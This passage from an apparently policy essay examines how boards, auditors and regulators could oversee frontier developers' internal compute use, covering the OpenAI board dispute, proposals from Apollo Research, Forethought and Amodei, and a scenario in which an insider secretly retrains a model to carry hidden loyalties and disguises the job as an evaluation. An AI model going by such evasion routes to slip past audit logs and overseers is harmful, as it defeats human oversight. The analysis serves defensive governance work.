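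The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

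Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a more critical account in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information several times about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied by citing the outside review's conclusions.

The two accounts disagree about how serious Altman's conduct was, but both describe directors who no longer trusted what he told them. A workload record would not have settled most of their disagreements, but it could have settled some factual ones, such as whether the company was preparing a large new service, without anyone having to take Altman's word. It might also have helped the board persuade the staff, who had received almost no explanation for the dismissal. Employees may be less willing to defend a chief executive when directors can point to a specific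 job he ordered.

OpenAI was unusual because its directors answered to a nonprofit's mission and not to shareholders. Investors and employees still reversed the board's decision without having any board votes. Directors of an ordinary company would face the same pressure, and shareholders could also vote them out.

### Where the proposals would send internal reports

Most proposals for overseeing internal work involve people both inside and outside the company. Apollo Research recommends two new internal bodies, an Internal Deployment Team to monitor how staff use advanced models and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about that use. The Overseeing Board is a specialist body and need not be the company's board of directors. Before using a new system internally, the company would give selected staff and government agencies a document describing the system's abilities,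 test results and safeguards. Usage rules would set out who could access the system and for what purpose.

Apollo Research based these recommendations partly on its review of chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation. The review found that companies in these industries must often control who handles a dangerous product before it reaches the market, even if it never does. Rules in these industries are a closer parallel for internal workloads than the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models depend on whether a developer places the model on the market. The comparison is limited because an inspector can count containers of a pathogen more easily than copies of a model.

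Forethought, a research organisation, focused on the threat from insiders in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. It recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and how they use their computing power. It also recommends security measures that work against senior executives, and audits that look for hidden loyalties in models. It wants governments to increase their oversight of developers, with enough expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch. Involving the legislature addresses the danger that a president or minister is part of the plot.

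Internal auditors could give a board the technical help it lacks. In a 2023 paper, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team could find risk controls that don't work and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett also warned that senior managers can capture such a team. They often influence its budget and its members' careers, even when it formally reports to directors.

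Other proposals give the state a larger role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests reports on data centre use as a next step in national regulation, along with risk assessments and approvals before training. An international agency could then monitor the national systems. A data centre usage report is closer to a workload record than anything the Biden order required, because it covers what the machines did as well as how powerful they were. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that effective governance needs visibility into how frontier capabilities are changing.

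*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators within developers and giving them access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. An embedded evaluator would have much of a board's access and some of a regulator's independence. They could look at a list of jobs every day, question the people who ran them, and recognise an odd explanation.

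Evaluators' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a separate framework for regulation that would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and notify a government agency of serious security incidents within 15 days.

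It also matters whom the evaluators can tell. Amodei wants every developer to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", as Stanton quotes him. If a law required disclosure only to evaluators, a chief executive might be able to keep their concerns inside the company. Requiring evaluators to report serious concerns to a regulator would mean that an executive who wanted to hide a risk had to mislead the evaluators as well as the board.

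The November principles would let the government block internal training and use, even for projects that never lead to a product. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But the risk assessments he proposes would start when there is a new frontier model, so an overnight job that gave an existing model a hidden loyalty might not trigger one.

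### What investors learn

Securities filings would add little. Publicly traded companies have to disclose material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to affect investors' decisions. A job of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on the example cluster, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is 0.003% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, too little for investors to notice in the accounts.

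Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft of voluntary guidance, suggests that companies explain in their securities filings which directors oversee AI, what information the board receives, and how problems reach it. Investors could then learn that a committee receives workload reports, though they would not see the reports. The draft also cautions that long descriptions of internal structures are unlikely to be material to investors. It rates securities filings as a main source for investors, regulators and insurers, but of limited use to safety researchers.

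### Testing one record with two recipients

In a combined system, the developer would keep a single log of every job run on its chips. Each entry would give the job's time, number of chips, and purpose, the models it used or changed, and the people who requested and approved it. Internal auditors would report to a committee of independent directors and give it the full log. The regulator would receive a summary of the company's total capacity, the chip-hours used for each type of work, and the number of jobs that changed an advanced model. Staff could report concerns directly to the committee or the regulator.

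Suppose an insider uses the example cluster for one night to retrain the company's best model and records the job as an "evaluation". The private job makes up about 8% of the 9 million chip-hours that the developer's monthly accounts show for experiments and staff use. That total could easily vary by more than 8% from month to month, so the regulator's summary would probably look normal.

The auditors would have a better chance of catching the false label. The full record would show a job that occupied the whole cluster for seven hours and saved a changed copy of the company's best model. An evaluation doesn't normally change the model it tests, so the record would conflict with the "evaluation" label. This works only if software records the change automatically, because the person who requested the job could falsify that field as well as the purpose.

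Misuse of a finished model would be harder to find. In the earlier example, 20 employees running 2,000 copies for a month used about 800 chips, or 576,000 chip-hours. Their work changed no model and would look like ordinary staff use in the record. The auditors would need to know which version of the model the employees used and whether it had its safety filters. They might also have to read samples of what the employees asked it to do.

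The result also depends on who is involved.

| Who is behind the job | Board committee with the full record | Regulator with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | Likely to find it and able to act | Unlikely to notice |
| The chief executive, with honest auditors | Likely to find it, but may face pressure to drop the matter | Unlikely to notice unless somebody reports it |
| The chief executive and the people who keep the record | Sees a false record | Sees a false summary, but may find a conflict with outside records |
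| The chief executive and most of the board | May find it and do nothing | Depends on staff or a dissenting director |
| Company leaders and senior officials | May find it and do nothing | May receive a warning and ignore it |

The combined system therefore works best against a researcher acting alone, and against a chief executive who has not yet won over the board or the record keepers. Its biggest weakness is that both recipients rely on the same record. The developer could reduce this weakness by sending the regulator a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the full record, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anybody edited the file later. The regulator would learn nothing about the jobs from the code, but an executive could not safely delete an entry after the auditors had asked about it. A fingerprint would not expose an entry that was false from the start.

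The regulator would also need the power to demand the full record when it had a reason to. Otherwise, if an employee warned it about a job, it would have only a summary that omitted the job. With that power, the regulator could leave most of the sensitive detail inside the company and ask for the records of a particular night, which would reduce the security problem but not remove it.

Direct reports from staff matter most in the last three rows of the table, where the people at the top are already involved. Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use. The law also already includes part of a system for direct staff reports. A large developer must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee accuses an officer or director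 of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. The law also protects those employees if they go to the authorities.

However, the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster might be the first to see an unexplained job but might not be protected. A rule on workload records would need to protect everyone who can see the records, including contractors.

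If company leaders and senior officials were colluding, employees would need another place to report concerns. A large American developer that sells in Europe already answers to the European Commission, California and the US federal government. Sending the summary to more than one of these governments would make it harder for any one of them to suppress a warning, but would also give intruders more places to steal it from.
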